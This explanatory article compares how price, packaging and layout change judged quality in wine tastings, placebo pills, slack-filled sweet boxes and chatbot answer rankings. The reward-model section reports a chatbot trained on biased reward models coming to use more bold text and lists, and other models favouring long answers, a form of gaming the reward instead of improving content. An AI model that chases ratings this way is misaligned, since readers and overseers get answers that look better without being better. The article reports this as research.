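# How presentation changes judged quality in consumer goods and chatbot answers

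## What counts as a presentation effect

A presentation effect is a change in how good people judge something to be when only the way it is offered has changed. Marketing researchers have looked for such effects in consumer goods since the 1950s, starting with people's tendency to treat a high price as a sign of quality. The same question now arises for chatbots, because public rankings and much of chatbot training rely on people's opinions of competing answers.

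In an experiment by Caltech and Stanford University, volunteers liked the same wine much more when it was presented as a $90 bottle than as a $10 one. For chatbots, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took answers formatted as lists, made a copy of each without the list formatting, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo choose between the two versions. It chose the list about 76% of the time, counting ties as half. A judge indifferent to formatting would have chosen it near 50% of the time.

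Presentation cues are features of how a maker or seller offers something, such as price, package, colour, list layout, length and tone, that can vary while the thing itself stays the same. They affect judged quality, the rating, vote or choice a person gives, as distinct from how good the thing proves to be on a separate test. In *Consumer Perceptions of Price, Quality, and Value*, Zeithaml (1988) made a similar distinction between perceived quality, the buyer's judgment of a product's excellence, and objective quality, its measured superiority against a standard set in advance.

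The separate test can also be disputed, because somebody has to choose which attributes it covers and how much weight each gets. For this reason, Zeithaml allowed that objective quality may not exist. She cites research for General Electric in which managers expected customers to judge appliances by workmanship, performance and form, but customers judged them by appearance, ease of cleaning and durability.

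### Three things a cue can do

A cue is informative when it correlates with quality across the options people choose among. Price does so weakly. Rao and Monroe's *The Effect of Price, Brand Name, and Store Name on Buyers' Perceptions* (1989) cites an average correlation of .27 between price and actual quality, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The relation varies by product category. In one comparison of prices with consumer-magazine ratings that Zeithaml describes, more expensive products rated higher in 51% of 135 categories, showed no relation to rating in 35%, and rated lower in 14%. A shopper who always buys the more expensive product therefore gets slightly better goods on average, but tends to get worse ones in about one category in seven.

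A cue such as a price or label can also change the experience itself, making an identical product taste or work better. This is called a marketing placebo effect. The wine experiment may be an example, because a brain region that researchers associate with pleasantness was more active at the higher price. However, Antonio Rangel, one of the experimenters, acknowledged that he had no hard evidence that people felt more pleasure. For text, the closest equivalent is ease of reading. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar signposts helped people remember and apply what they had studied. Those participants were learning from teaching materials, not choosing between two answers, so the result may not fully apply to votes on chatbot answers. But if a list does help someone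 follow an answer, they are not mistaken to vote for it, even though the facts are the same.

A cue may also change only the judgment. If two bags of crisps hold the same weight, a shopper who picks the bigger bag gets no more to eat.

Whether a cue is evidence of quality depends on the setting as well as the cue itself. A higher price may be evidence of better wine in a shop, but it could not be in the Caltech experiment, where both glasses held the same wine.

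### Why people lean on cues

Research on cue utilisation examines which features buyers use to judge quality when they cannot easily inspect it. It starts from the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic cues, which the marketing researchers Olson and Jacoby drew in 1972. Intrinsic cues are part of the physical product and cannot be changed without changing it, such as the flavour, colour, texture and sweetness of a fruit drink. Extrinsic cues, such as price, brand name and the amount of advertising, are outside the product. Zeithaml argues that buyers rely on extrinsic cues when they cannot examine a product before buying it for the first time, when checking would take more effort than they think it worth, and when quality is hard to assess even after use, as with insurance or a major car repair. They rely on intrinsic cues when these predict quality well. Many of the women she interviewed,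 especially those worried about their children's teeth, judged fruit drinks by whether they were "100% juice".

Researchers have disagreed about how much price affects buyers' judgments of quality. Zeithaml reviewed nearly 90 studies and concluded that price and perceived quality have no general relation. A year later, Rao and Monroe pooled 36 laboratory studies of price, brand and store name and found a relation. Price accounted for about 12% of the variation in judged quality, brand name for about 14%, and store name for 5%, which was too little to distinguish from zero. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because an average effect need not hold for every product. In the pooled studies, the effect of price varied more than sampling error would explain, and it grew with the gap between the prices shown.

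Economists have studied when buyers should trust cues such as price and advertising. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality*, modeled a firm launching a product whose quality buyers discover only by using it. The firm chooses an introductory price and how much to advertise. The content of the ads need not be informative. Erdem, Keane and Sun (2008), in *A Dynamic Model of Brand Choice*, explain that advertising can signal quality because producers of good products get more repeat sales, so the first sales from advertising are worth more to them in the long run.

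Advertising can separate good sellers from bad when only the good ones profit from it. Suppose a launch campaign costs 50. If the product is good, buyers come back, and the sales the campaign wins are worth 80 over time. If it is poor, they buy only once, and the sales are worth 20. The good firm would gain 30 by advertising and the poor firm would lose 30, so only the good firm advertises, and buyers are right to trust heavy advertising. Kirmani and Rao (2000), in *No Pain, No Gain*, call this a separating equilibrium. If the campaign cost only 10, both firms would profit from it and advertise, so buyers could no longer tell them apart by their advertising. This is a pooling equilibrium.

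A high price can signal quality in a similar way. It costs the firm nothing up front, but a firm whose product disappoints loses the later sales it was counting on. A very low introductory price can also signal quality if buyers can see that the firm is selling at a loss it could recover only from returning customers. This argument assumes fairly thoughtful buyers. Kirmani and Rao report that consumers do not spontaneously reason this way when they judge quality, and that they may see very heavy advertising before a launch as a sign of desperation. The argument also gives little reason to trust the layout of a chatbot's answer. Any model can easily use bold type, so if it wins votes, weak models gain from using it as well as strong ones. The result is pooling, in which bold type does not distinguish weak models from strong ones. Any link between layout and quality would need another source,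 for instance better models also being better at organising an answer.

Buyers may be relying on attribute substitution, a process the psychologists Kahneman and Frederick (2002) proposed in *Representativeness Revisited*. Someone trying to assess one attribute of a thing (the target attribute) instead assesses a related attribute that comes to mind more readily (the heuristic attribute), and gives the result as the answer to the original question. Kahneman (2002) notes in his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, that people normally do not notice the swap.

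His lecture describes a strict test of the idea. Participants read a sketch of a fictitious graduate student, Tom W. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely he resembled a typical student in each, and another ranked the same fields by how likely he was to be studying them. The average rankings correlated at .97. But the sketch best fitted the less populated fields, and the experimenters had given the second group good reason to distrust it, so careful reasoning would have moved the more populated fields up the likelihood ranking. By the same process, a taster judging how good a wine is may instead report how expensive it seems, and a reader comparing two answers may report which looks more thorough.

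Substitution often works well enough. Kahneman compares it to judging a mountain's distance by how blurred it looks. Blur is a good cue, but on hazy days it makes mountains seem farther away than they are. People can see the haze and could correct for it, but mostly they do not. This is some reason to doubt that telling judges to disregard a cue will be enough to stop it from influencing them.

### What a study has to hold fixed

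To show a presentation effect, a researcher has to keep the product identical, change only the cue, and randomize which version each person gets or the order in which they get them. A systematic difference in ratings then comes from the cue. A blind test instead hides the price, brand and maker, so it measures what judges think of the product without that information.

The design of an experiment can change the size of the effect it finds, even when the experiment is sound. In the studies that Rao and Monroe pooled, price accounted for about 20% of the variation in judged quality when each participant rated products at several prices, and about 10% when each saw only one. Participants who see several prices may guess the researcher's hypothesis and give the answers they think are expected. The larger figure is not simply wrong, though, because having each person rate several prices also removes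 differences between individuals that would otherwise obscure the effect.

Without such control, a correlation between a cue and high ratings does not show a presentation effect. The usual problem is a confounder, a factor that affects both the cue and the judgment, making them correlate even if neither causes the other. Expensive bottles may get better ratings because they hold better wine. In about 50,000 human votes from a chatbot ranking site that Zhang and colleagues examined, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. Voters may like length, or the longer answers may more often have contained a step that the shorter ones left out.

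Zilinskas and colleagues met the same difficulty in French data covering 116 models. Models that used more bold text, lists and headers on average tended to get higher ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. Layout may sway voters regardless of content, or stronger models may produce clearer structure as part of a better answer. The researchers say they cannot determine from their data how much each explanation contributes, and they call for an experiment that varies presentation while holding the content fixed.

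The stripped lists come close to that experiment, but the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and other programs. Zhang and colleagues therefore have experimental evidence that layout sways machine judges, but only correlational evidence that it sways people. Length is harder to separate from content. Removing bold type from an answer leaves every word in place, but shortening the answer removes words, and someone has to judge in each case whether those words were substance or padding.

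### How votes become scores and training

Chatbot ranking sites collect judgments without needing an answer key. The best-known site opened as Chatbot Arena in 2023, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since 2026. The French government runs a similar site, Compar:IA. On both sites, a user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the user votes for one in a comparison called a battle. The user learns which models they were only after voting.

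Raw win rates would flatter a model that had met only weak opponents. Ranking sites therefore use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 that turns wins and losses in pairs into one strength score per competitor:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(a - b)))

Here a and b are the strengths of models A and B. If the strengths are equal, exp(0) is 1 and the probability is one half. The probability depends only on the gap between the strengths, and the odds that A wins (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) equal exp(a - b). Fitting the statistical model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable.

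Leaderboards usually put these strengths on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A 100-point lead then means odds of 10^(100/400), or about 1.78 to one, so the leading model should win about 64% of the votes between the two (1.78/2.78), leaving ties aside. A 200-point lead means about 76%. Only the differences between scores matter, so the 1000 on which Zilinskas and colleagues centre theirs is just a reference point.

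The strength score reflects everything that wins votes. If a model puts bold text in every answer and voters like bold text, its score rises just as it would if its answers were more accurate. So Arena's researchers later added terms to the formula for length and for markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headers, bold text and lists.

Developers also use preferences to train chatbots. People, or other models standing in for them, choose the better of two answers to a prompt, many thousands of times. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. This is usually again a Bradley-Terry model, with the scores of two answers in place of a and b, and training adjusts it so that preferred answers tend to score higher. The chatbot then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes answers like the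 high-scoring ones more likely.

Reward models can pick up the biases of the judges whose preferences they are trained on. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports that reward models often rate long answers highly whether or not they help, and it also treats bold text and exclamation marks as sources of bias. A small amount of skewed data can be enough to create a bias. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on preference data from which they had deleted every example containing a list, and it chose the list version in 51% of otherwise identical pairs. When they added pairs in which the list version always won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, it chose the list version 77.5% of the time. A chatbot in training can change its layout more easily than it can improve its content. When Zhang and colleagues used their reward models to train a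 small Llama chatbot that already favoured bold text and lists, it came to use both more, even when the reward model's training data had no added skewed pairs.

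## Price tags on wine, energy drinks and pills

Much of the research on whether price can change how something tastes builds on a wine experiment at Caltech and Stanford. In *Marketing actions can modulate neural representations of experienced pleasantness*, Plassmann, O'Doherty and colleagues (2008) pumped Cabernet Sauvignon into the mouths of 20 people lying in an fMRI scanner, which measures blood flow in the brain as a sign of neural activity. The volunteers believed they were tasting five wines, identified by price, in a study of how sampling time affects flavour, but there were only three. They tasted a $5 wine presented at both $5 and $45, a $90 wine presented at both $90 and $10, and a $35 wine presented only at $35, which was included to make the repeats harder to spot.

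The volunteers found the wines more pleasant the higher the stated price, even when the wine was the same. Press coverage at the time reported that the $90 wine scored less than half as well when the label said $10. The stated price made no difference to how intense they found the taste. According to the university's announcement, Stanford News' *Price tag can change the way people experience wine, study shows* (2008), they said they could taste five different wines. (The announcement mentions only 11 participants, all men, but the published study had 20.)

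Later the volunteers tasted the wines again without prices. They no longer rated two servings of the same wine differently, so the price labels had caused the earlier difference. Their ratings did not rise with retail price, and according to Caltech's press release, they now liked the $5 wine best.

At higher stated prices, the scans showed more activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that researchers associate with pleasantness. They showed no effect of price on primary taste areas, such as the insula. Together with the unchanged intensity ratings, this suggests that the volunteers sensed much the same thing each time but valued it differently.

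### What a scan can show about enjoyment

Baba Shiv, one of the experimenters, told Stanford News that price "can actually affect real quality". The Last Psychiatrist similarly argued in a blog post, *Raising Wine Prices Makes Wine Taste Better* (2008), that taste is not a fixed property of the liquid, so someone who enjoys a wine more because of its price really does enjoy it more. The blogger suggested that an objective study would have asked people to pick out which wines were the same. Masset and Raub's *Make wine shine* (2022) suggests that people might do badly at this. In three experiments, the researchers served tasters some wines more than once while varying cues about price, expert rating and prestige, and none of the tasters realised that some of the wines were identical.

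Shiv's claim holds only if the higher ratings reflect more pleasure, and the scans are only indirect evidence that they do. People who report enjoying a taste tend to show more activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, but expecting something good might also raise activity there. The scans are stronger evidence if the region responds to little besides pleasure. *What Can the Brain Teach Us about Winemaking?* gives some support for this. It scanned people drinking wines that differed in alcohol content but were chosen to be equally pleasant. It found no difference in how the orbitofrontal cortex responded, although the cerebellum and the right insula did respond differently. This is what we would expect if the orbitofrontal cortex tracks liking, but failing to find a difference is weaker evidence than finding one.

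Labels other than price also have this effect. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* describes an experiment in which people smelled the same odour labelled either "Cheddar cheese" or "Body odor". They found it more pleasant when it was labelled as cheese, and activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex changed accordingly.

*Wining about Neuroeconomics* (2008), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, asked why the researchers did not simply ask people which wine they liked best. The ratings alone show that price changes what people report. The scans mainly add information about timing. The brain's response to price appeared while the wine was in the mouth, before anyone gave a rating. This makes it less likely that the volunteers tasted no difference and just rated the expensive wine higher afterwards, but it does not rule out that they were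 thinking about the price as they drank.

Shiv's colleague Rangel told Caltech that if the brain's reading of an experience is noisy, it makes sense to combine that reading with other information, such as price, which most people correctly believe is correlated with quality. Suppose a drinker would score a wine 4 out of 10 on taste alone but expects an 8 from a bottle labeled $90. If taste gets three-quarters of the weight and price the rest, the drinker's score is 5. If the bottle is labeled $10 and the drinker expects a 2, the score is 3.5.

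On this account, people who can judge taste more precisely should rely less on the label. Shiv instead guessed that wine enthusiasts would show a larger effect because they care more.

### From the price to the rating

Schmidt, Skvortsova and colleagues (2017), in *How context alters value*, reproduced the effect on ratings and tried to trace the steps between price and rating. Plassmann was among the researchers, so this was not an independent replication. Participants tasted three wines that each sold for €12 a bottle, under stated prices of €3, €6 and €18. In half the trials, they also paid a tenth of the stated price from money they had earned beforehand. Each person tasted 108 samples, totalling less than a glass. The researchers recruited 54 people but analysed data from only 30, mostly because the others had moved their heads too much in the scanner.

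On a nine-point scale, participants gave the wines an average of 4.19 at €3 and 5.21 at €18. Having to pay made no difference, which counts against the idea that people rate an expensive wine highly to justify what they spent on it.

To find brain regions that might carry the effect, Schmidt and colleagues used mediation analysis. This divides the effect of price on ratings into a part that runs through a region's activity and a part that does not. Leaving out the error terms, it uses three equations:

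rating = c × price

activity = a × price

rating = b × activity + c′ × price

Here c is the total effect of price on the rating, and a is its effect on the region's activity. The coefficient b shows how the rating varies with activity when price is held constant, and c′ is the effect of price after accounting for activity. In the simplest case, c − c′ = a × b. Suppose a high price adds 1 point to the rating and 2 units to the region's activity, and each unit of activity goes with 0.2 extra points. The region accounts for 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 of the point, and 0.6 remains. When a and b differ between people, their covariance must be added to the product of their averages, because the average product is larger if people with a high a tend to have a high b.

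Three regions passed this test. Two of them, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex and the ventral striatum, make up what the researchers call the brain's valuation system. The third, the anterior prefrontal cortex, may combine incoming information with memories, such as beliefs about how expensive wine should taste. Price still had a direct effect on ratings after the researchers accounted for each region, so no single region fully explains the effect of price.

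Some people seem more susceptible than others. Seventeen of the participants also played a game in which they won money by guessing which box hid a circle. Those whose valuation system responded more strongly to winning also showed a stronger brain response to price. Plassmann and Weber reported a similar link in a 2015 study of wine and milkshakes. According to AuntMinnie's *MRI shows how cheap wine can taste so good*, strong reward-seekers and people with low self-awareness were more easily swayed.

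The evidence that price changes ratings through brain activity is weaker than the diagram might suggest. The researchers randomized the price but could not randomize brain activity, so something else, such as how closely a person was paying attention, could have raised both the activity and the rating. The price also stayed on the screen during the tasting. No region's result remained statistically significant under the strictest correction for searching the whole brain, and the main results depend on a more lenient test of regions chosen in advance. The researchers also found a response to price in the insula, where the 2008 experiment had found none, so it is unclear whether price affects early taste processing or only the later valuation.

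### Raising the price and lowering it

When people rate a product higher with a high price than with a low one, the high price may have raised the rating, the low price may have lowered it, or both. Telling these apart requires a rating without a price. Schmidt and colleagues had their participants taste the wines blind a week after the scan, and the average rating was 5.03. Compared with that, the €3 label lowered ratings by about 0.8 points, while the €18 label raised them by only about 0.2, too little to distinguish from zero. When a low price makes a product seem worse, researchers call it a nocebo effect, the reverse of a placebo effect.

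The blind tasting is an imperfect baseline because participants drank larger samples, outside the scanner. The price labels were also unevenly spaced around the wines' real price of €12, since €3 is a quarter of that price and €18 is only one and a half times it.

*Price information influences the subjective experience of wine* (Werner, Birkhaeuer and colleagues, 2021) reports a framed field experiment, which takes place in a natural setting with people who know they are taking part. At a public evening at the University of Basel, 140 visitors each tasted three Italian red wines twice, once with a price and once without, in six small glasses served in random order. The cheap wine carried either its real price of 10 Swiss francs or a false price of 40, and the expensive wine either its real price of 65 or a false price of 16, so the price was raised and lowered by about the same factor. The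 middle wine always carried its real price of 32.

| Wine | No price | Real price | False price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap (10 francs) | 2.53 | 2.53 | 3.04 at 40 francs |
| Middle (32 francs) | 2.68 | 2.66 | none |
| Expensive (65 francs) | 2.36 | 2.60 | 2.36 at 16 francs |

On a scale from 1 to 6, raising the price of the cheap wine increased its average pleasantness rating by half a point. Lowering the price of the expensive wine reduced its rating by about a quarter of a point, which was not statistically significant. Werner and colleagues conclude that only raising the price changed people's experience.

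However, the researchers' own analysis does not support a difference in size between the effects of raising and lowering the price. If these effects were equal and opposite, they would cancel out, and wines with false prices would score the same on average as wines with real ones. They tested for that average difference and did not find one (p = 0.42). The data are compatible with equal effects and also with a larger effect from raising the price.

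The evidence for the increase is also modest. The reported p-value of 0.02 is one-sided, so it counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would put it just under the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers did not correct for running many tests, and they call for replication. They also suggest that price may have had less effect amid the noise, smells and colours of a public event than in a scanner, where there was little else to notice.

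Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a low price hurts a wine's ratings more than a high price helps them. In a pilot reported in *Half-Blind Tasting* (Goldstein, 2020), a $5 tag hurt a wine more than a $50 tag helped it, in line with the result of Schmidt and colleagues. In *When does the price affect the taste?* (Almenberg and Dreber, 2011), a high price raised ratings but a low price did not reduce them. Goldstein designed his method to avoid deceiving participants, since economists often object to experiments that do. Masset and Raub still count it as implicit deception, because participants drink the same wine several times without suspecting it.

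One possible explanation is that the effect depends on what people expect before they see a price. A $5 tag will disappoint someone who expected a decent bottle, but not someone who expected cheap wine. None of these experiments measured that expectation. The size of the effect probably also depends on the wine. Weber, who worked on the 2017 study, says in Neuroscience News' *Why Expensive Wine Appears to Taste Better* that the marketing placebo effect has limits.

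### Before or after the first sip

Varying when people learn the price is another way to test whether it changes their experience of the wine or only the rating they report. If the price only changes the score people think they should give, learning it after drinking but before rating should have the same effect as learning it before drinking. If it changes the tasting itself, people have to learn it before they drink for it to have an effect.

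Siegrist and Cousin (2009), in *Expectations influence sensory experience in a wine tasting*, tested this with a critic's review instead of a price. The 136 tasters received either a positive or a negative review attributed to Robert Parker, some before tasting and others after tasting but before rating. Among those who received the review before tasting, the negative review led to lower ratings than the positive one. The review made no such difference among those who received it after tasting. Siegrist and Cousin conclude that the information changed the tasting experience and not only the overall assessment afterwards.

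Almenberg and Dreber also varied when tasters learned the price, which was either high or low. Learning the high price before tasting raised ratings considerably, but only among women. Nothing in the other wine experiments explains why men would be unaffected, and effects that appear in only one subgroup often fail to replicate. Almenberg and Dreber conclude that hosts can safely reveal what a wine cost, since revealing a high price helps much more than revealing a low one hurts.

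These experiments are better evidence of changed experience than the brain scans, because they randomize whether people get the information before or after tasting, which distinguishes the two explanations. They don't rule out a third explanation, which is that people form an opinion when they taste a wine and are then reluctant to revise it. A late review would then have no effect even if an early one worked only by influencing that first opinion. Siegrist and Cousin's participants may also not be typical. According to Vinterviews' *Expectations Influence Sense of Taste and Evaluation of Wine*, the researchers acknowledge that wine enthusiasts might change their rating afterwards to save face.

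### How informative wine prices are

Price tags can mislead wine buyers because expensive wine doesn't usually taste better in blind tastings. *Do more expensive wines taste better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) analyzed more than 6,000 blind tastings, in which 506 people rated 523 wines priced from $1.65 to $150 a bottle. The correlation between price and rating was small and negative, so people on average enjoyed the more expensive wines slightly less. The result held when the researchers compared each person's ratings only with that person's other ratings, which removes differences between generous and harsh tasters.

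People with wine training were different, though it is unclear by how much. In the April 2008 working paper, Goldstein and colleagues reported signs of a "positive" relationship between price and enjoyment for this group. In the published abstract, they used the weaker term "non-negative", which means that trained tasters did not like expensive wine less but may not have liked it more. Werner and colleagues nevertheless cite the study as showing that experts enjoyed expensive wines more.

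The main result has held up in smaller tests. Werner and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Ashton, who found no positive relation between price and enjoyment when members of another wine club tasted six wines blind. Werner's team found the same in their own blind tastings in Basel.

Research on critics' scores finds a clearer link. In *Wine Prices and Quality Ratings*, Oczkowski and Doucouliagos (2015) combined 180 statistical models of wine prices and found an average partial correlation of about 0.30 between price and quality rating. A partial correlation allows for the other factors in a model, such as region or vintage. Ratings therefore account for about 9% (0.30 squared) of the price variation that those other factors leave unexplained. The 0.30 average is close to the 0.27 correlation that Rao and Monroe cite for consumer goods in general.

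The two findings are compatible because they concern different people and different judgments. Goldstein and colleagues asked mostly ordinary drinkers how much they liked a wine, while the meta-analysis relies largely on experts, who score wines against professional standards. The Basel experiment suggests how liking and expert scores can differ. In blind tastings, visitors rated the cheap wine 2.73 for intensity on average, the middle one 3.22 and the expensive one 3.72. They could therefore detect a difference that went with price, but they did not like the stronger wines more, even though the critic James Suckling had given the expensive one 98 points out of 100.

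Critics' scores can also affect prices. Werner and colleagues cite a retail experiment in which publishing expert scores increased demand for wines with average or high scores and reduced it for those with low scores. If sellers respond by charging more for highly rated wines, price and score will be correlated even if most buyers could not taste the difference. Critics do not always taste blind, so a famous name or a high price may also influence their scores.

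Price is therefore a modest guide to what critics will think of a wine and a poor guide to how much a buyer would enjoy it blind. But people rarely drink wine blind, and if knowing the price raises their enjoyment, an expensive bottle will seem worth the money. According to the 2008 paper, as quoted by Stanford News, the brain uses experienced pleasantness to guide future choices. A buyer who enjoys a wine partly because it was expensive may therefore come to believe that expensive wine is better, and have little chance of finding out otherwise.

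### Puzzles and pain relief

Pleasure is hard to measure without relying on what people report, so researchers have looked for effects of price on other outcomes, such as performance. In *Placebo Effects of Marketing Actions*, Shiv, Carmon and Ariely (2005) sold people the same energy drink at its regular price or at a discount and then gave them word puzzles. Those who had paid full price solved more of them, as Stanford News also reports. The researchers attribute this to people who paid less expecting the drink to do less for them.

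The number of puzzles solved is a better measure than a pleasantness rating in one respect, because people cannot raise it just by being polite. They can still try harder or give up sooner, though. If a discount makes people expect less of the drink, and so of themselves, their performance really changes, but this may be because their effort changes rather than their mental sharpness.

Waber, Shiv and colleagues (2008), in *Commercial Features of Placebo and Therapeutic Efficacy*, did a similar experiment with pain. They gave 82 healthy volunteers a placebo described as a new painkiller similar to codeine. Half the volunteers read that it cost $2.50 a pill, and half that the price had been cut to 10 cents. Everyone received electric shocks to the wrist before and after taking it, at strengths adjusted to their own tolerance. In the full-price group, 85% reported less pain on average after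 the pill, compared with 61% in the discount group.

The experiment had no group that received shocks without a pill, so it cannot show how much of the relief in either group was due to the placebo. Some of it may have come from people getting used to the shocks. The experiment does show that the stated price changed the pain ratings, because volunteers were randomly assigned to a price. But those ratings are self-reports, and a volunteer who believes a pill is expensive may feel some pressure to say that it worked.

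A study of Parkinson's disease partly avoids that problem by measuring movement. Espay and colleagues (2015), in *Placebo Effect of Medication Cost in Parkinson Disease*, gave 12 patients two injections of salt water, describing them as versions of a new drug that cost $100 and $1,500 a dose. The patients' motor symptoms improved more after the supposedly expensive injection. The size of the benefit is uncertain with so few patients, but the result suggests that price can affect physical symptoms as well as what people say.

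## Packages with empty space

Knowing that a wine was expensive may add to the pleasure of drinking it, but a bigger box adds nothing to the sweets inside.

Slack fill is the difference between a container's capacity and the volume of product in it. Some slack fill is useful, such as the air in a bag of crisps, which helps keep them from breaking. Legislators and courts have tried to distinguish useful space from space that only makes a package look as if it holds more.

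### The American rule

Under US food law, a food is misbranded if its container is "so made, formed, or filled as to be misleading". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied this to empty space in a 1994 regulation, 21 CFR 100.100. eCFR's *PART 100—GENERAL*, the government's online edition, still carried the 1994 wording in June 2026. A container counts as misleading if buyers cannot fully see the contents and it has nonfunctional slack fill, meaning empty space that none of these six reasons explains:

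- The space protects the contents.
- The machines that close the package need it.
- The product unavoidably settles during shipping and handling.
- The package has a job to do, such as helping to prepare the food, and the maker makes this clear to buyers.
- The food comes in a reusable container with significant value of its own, such as a gift tin.
- The maker cannot fill the package further or make it smaller, for example because the required label needs room or a tiny package would be easy to steal.

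The regulation sets no maximum percentage of empty space, so the amount of empty space alone does not determine whether a package is legal. It also makes no exception for packages that carry an accurate net weight.

### A box of Junior Mints

Junior Mints are small chocolate-covered sweets that Tootsie Roll Industries sells in opaque boxes. In *Daniel v. Tootsie Roll Industries, LLC* (2018), a lawsuit over the product in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, the plaintiffs said that the 3.5-ounce box is 3.25 inches wide, 0.75 inches deep and 5.5 inches high, and that the mints reach a height of 3.125 inches.

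capacity = 3.25 × 0.75 × 5.5 = 13.4 cubic inches

fill = 3.25 × 0.75 × 3.125 = 7.6 cubic inches

slack fill = 13.4 − 7.6 = 5.8 cubic inches, or 43% of the capacity

The net weight on the front of the box is correct, but a full box of mints packed just as closely would hold about 6.2 ounces. A buyer who judged the amount by the size of the box and assumed it was full would expect about three-quarters more than they got. One plaintiff paid $1.49, or 43 cents an ounce. A full box at that price would have cost 24 cents an ounce.

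These sums do not show that the box broke the rule, because the 5.8 cubic inches might serve a purpose. The plaintiffs tried to rule this out by pointing to a 5-ounce box of Milk Duds, a caramel sweet of similar size and shape, which was 77% full. The judge gave the comparison little weight, because the FDA had found that the space a product needs varies widely even among similar products, depending on how easily they break and how precisely the machines fill the packages. The FDA had refused to set a numerical limit for the same reason.

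The plaintiffs also made a closer comparison, with Tootsie Roll's 4.13-ounce box of Junior Mints. They said it had the same outside dimensions and was filled nearly half an inch higher. If so, the box with less candy did not need all of its empty space. The company replied that the 4.13-ounce box was a sixteenth of an inch deeper, which gave it over 9% more volume. The judge did not decide this point because she dismissed the case on other grounds.

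### Judging volume by eye

Shoppers who assume that a box is full can also misjudge how much it would hold. In *Vital dimensions in volume perception*, Raghubir and Krishna (1999) compared containers of equal capacity but different proportions and found that people judged the taller ones to be larger. According to Xing's *Notes on Raghubir and Krishna (1999)*, this held even when participants were doing another mental task or had a strong motive to be accurate. People also preferred the taller containers when they had a choice.

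The error reversed after people drank. They believed they had drunk less from a tall container than from a short one, though they had drunk more, and they were less satisfied. The researchers compare this to the size-weight illusion, in which the larger of two equally heavy objects feels lighter because people expected it to be heavier. By the same reasoning, an oversized package might persuade people to buy a product but then make the contents seem meagre, which could reduce repeat sales. However, these experiments tested the shape of containers, not empty space inside them.

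The effect of a glass's height on how much people pour depends on the serving size. In a study by Caljouw and van Wijck (2014), participants filling glasses generously with lemonade poured 9% more into tall, narrow glasses than into short, wide ones, but when pouring a small amount, like a shot, they poured 3% more into the short, wide glasses. Health professionals who recommend tall glasses for drinking less may therefore be giving bad advice for full servings.

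Chandon and Ordabayeva (2009), in *Supersize in One Dimension, Downsize in Three Dimensions*, looked at changes in size, using three laboratory experiments and two field studies. They found that perceived size follows a power function:

perceived size = k × (actual size)^b, with b less than 1

Here k is a constant that sets the scale. Because b is less than 1, perceived size grows more slowly than actual size. If b is 0.68, a package with twice the volume looks only about 1.6 times as large (2^0.68 ≈ 1.6). People underestimated the change in size more when height, width and length all changed than when only one did.

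INSEAD Knowledge's *The impact of changing packaging and portion sizes* reports that people who had to triple a dose of alcohol did so accurately in cylindrical glasses, where only the height of the liquid changes. In conical martini glasses, where the liquid also widens as it rises, they poured almost four times the original dose.

Ordabayeva (2013) explains in *How to manage consumers' packaging perceptions* that people add the changes in height, width and length when they should multiply them. If each side of a popcorn box grows by 26%, its volume doubles, because 1.26 × 1.26 × 1.26 is about 2. Adding the three changes gives an increase of only 78%.

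This explanation is probably too simple. If people strictly added the changes in height, width and length, they would have overfilled the martini glass even more than they did. The liquid would look tripled once each dimension had grown by two-thirds, when its volume would be 4.6 times the original. Doubling a package also doesn't always look like a 78% increase. Chandon puts the apparent increase at 50 to 70% in a later INSEAD Knowledge article, *Why It's So Hard to Reverse Food Supersizing*.

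A manufacturer could use the adding rule to hide a cut in volume. Suppose a box becomes 64% taller while its width and depth each shrink by 32%. The changes add up to zero, so by this rule the box should look the same size. But its volume falls by 24%, because 1.64 × 0.68 × 0.68 is about 0.76. Ordabayeva reports using the rule to design packages with up to 24% less volume that would look unchanged to consumers.

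Keeping the old proportions should hide much less of the reduction. The same 24% cut would shrink each side by about 9%, and those changes add up to about 26%, so the package should look at least as reduced as it is. Chandon had earlier advised companies with rising costs to shrink all three dimensions because people would not notice. That advice is doubtful given his later results, which INSEAD Knowledge describes as showing "amazingly accurate" judgments of reductions.

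A taller, thinner box can mislead even when it is full. Because it has no slack fill, 21 CFR 100.100 would not apply to it, although the broader ban on containers "made" or "formed" to mislead might.

### More is not the same as better

All these experiments concern judged quantity. Most of the evidence suggests that a bigger package does not also make people think the product itself is better.

Yan, Sengupta and Wyer ran a series of studies in which students judged potato chips, shampoo, laundry detergent, orange juice and vitamin pills in packages of different sizes. The students rated the same product higher in quality when it came in the smaller package, according to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2016). The students assumed from experience that small packages cost more per unit of volume, and took the higher unit price as a sign of quality. This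 held for both food and non-food products.

The researchers also reversed the result. When students saw only the total price and were too distracted to work out the unit price, they rated the larger package better because its total price was higher. Shoppers in a busy shop might therefore think that a big package contains a slightly better product, as well as more of it.

Yan and colleagues varied package size, not the empty space inside, so their studies do not show that slack fill raises judged quality. Shoppers who assume that an oversized box is full will think its unit price is lower than it is, and by the researchers' account this should make the product seem worse. The maker gains by appearing to offer better value. A long chatbot answer that adds little may work differently, because readers can take length as a sign of thoroughness, which is part of an answer's quality.

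### Whether a printed weight is enough

Most disputed packages are labeled with an accurate weight or volume. Manufacturers argue that buyers can read the quantity on the label, and judges have disagreed about whether this is enough.

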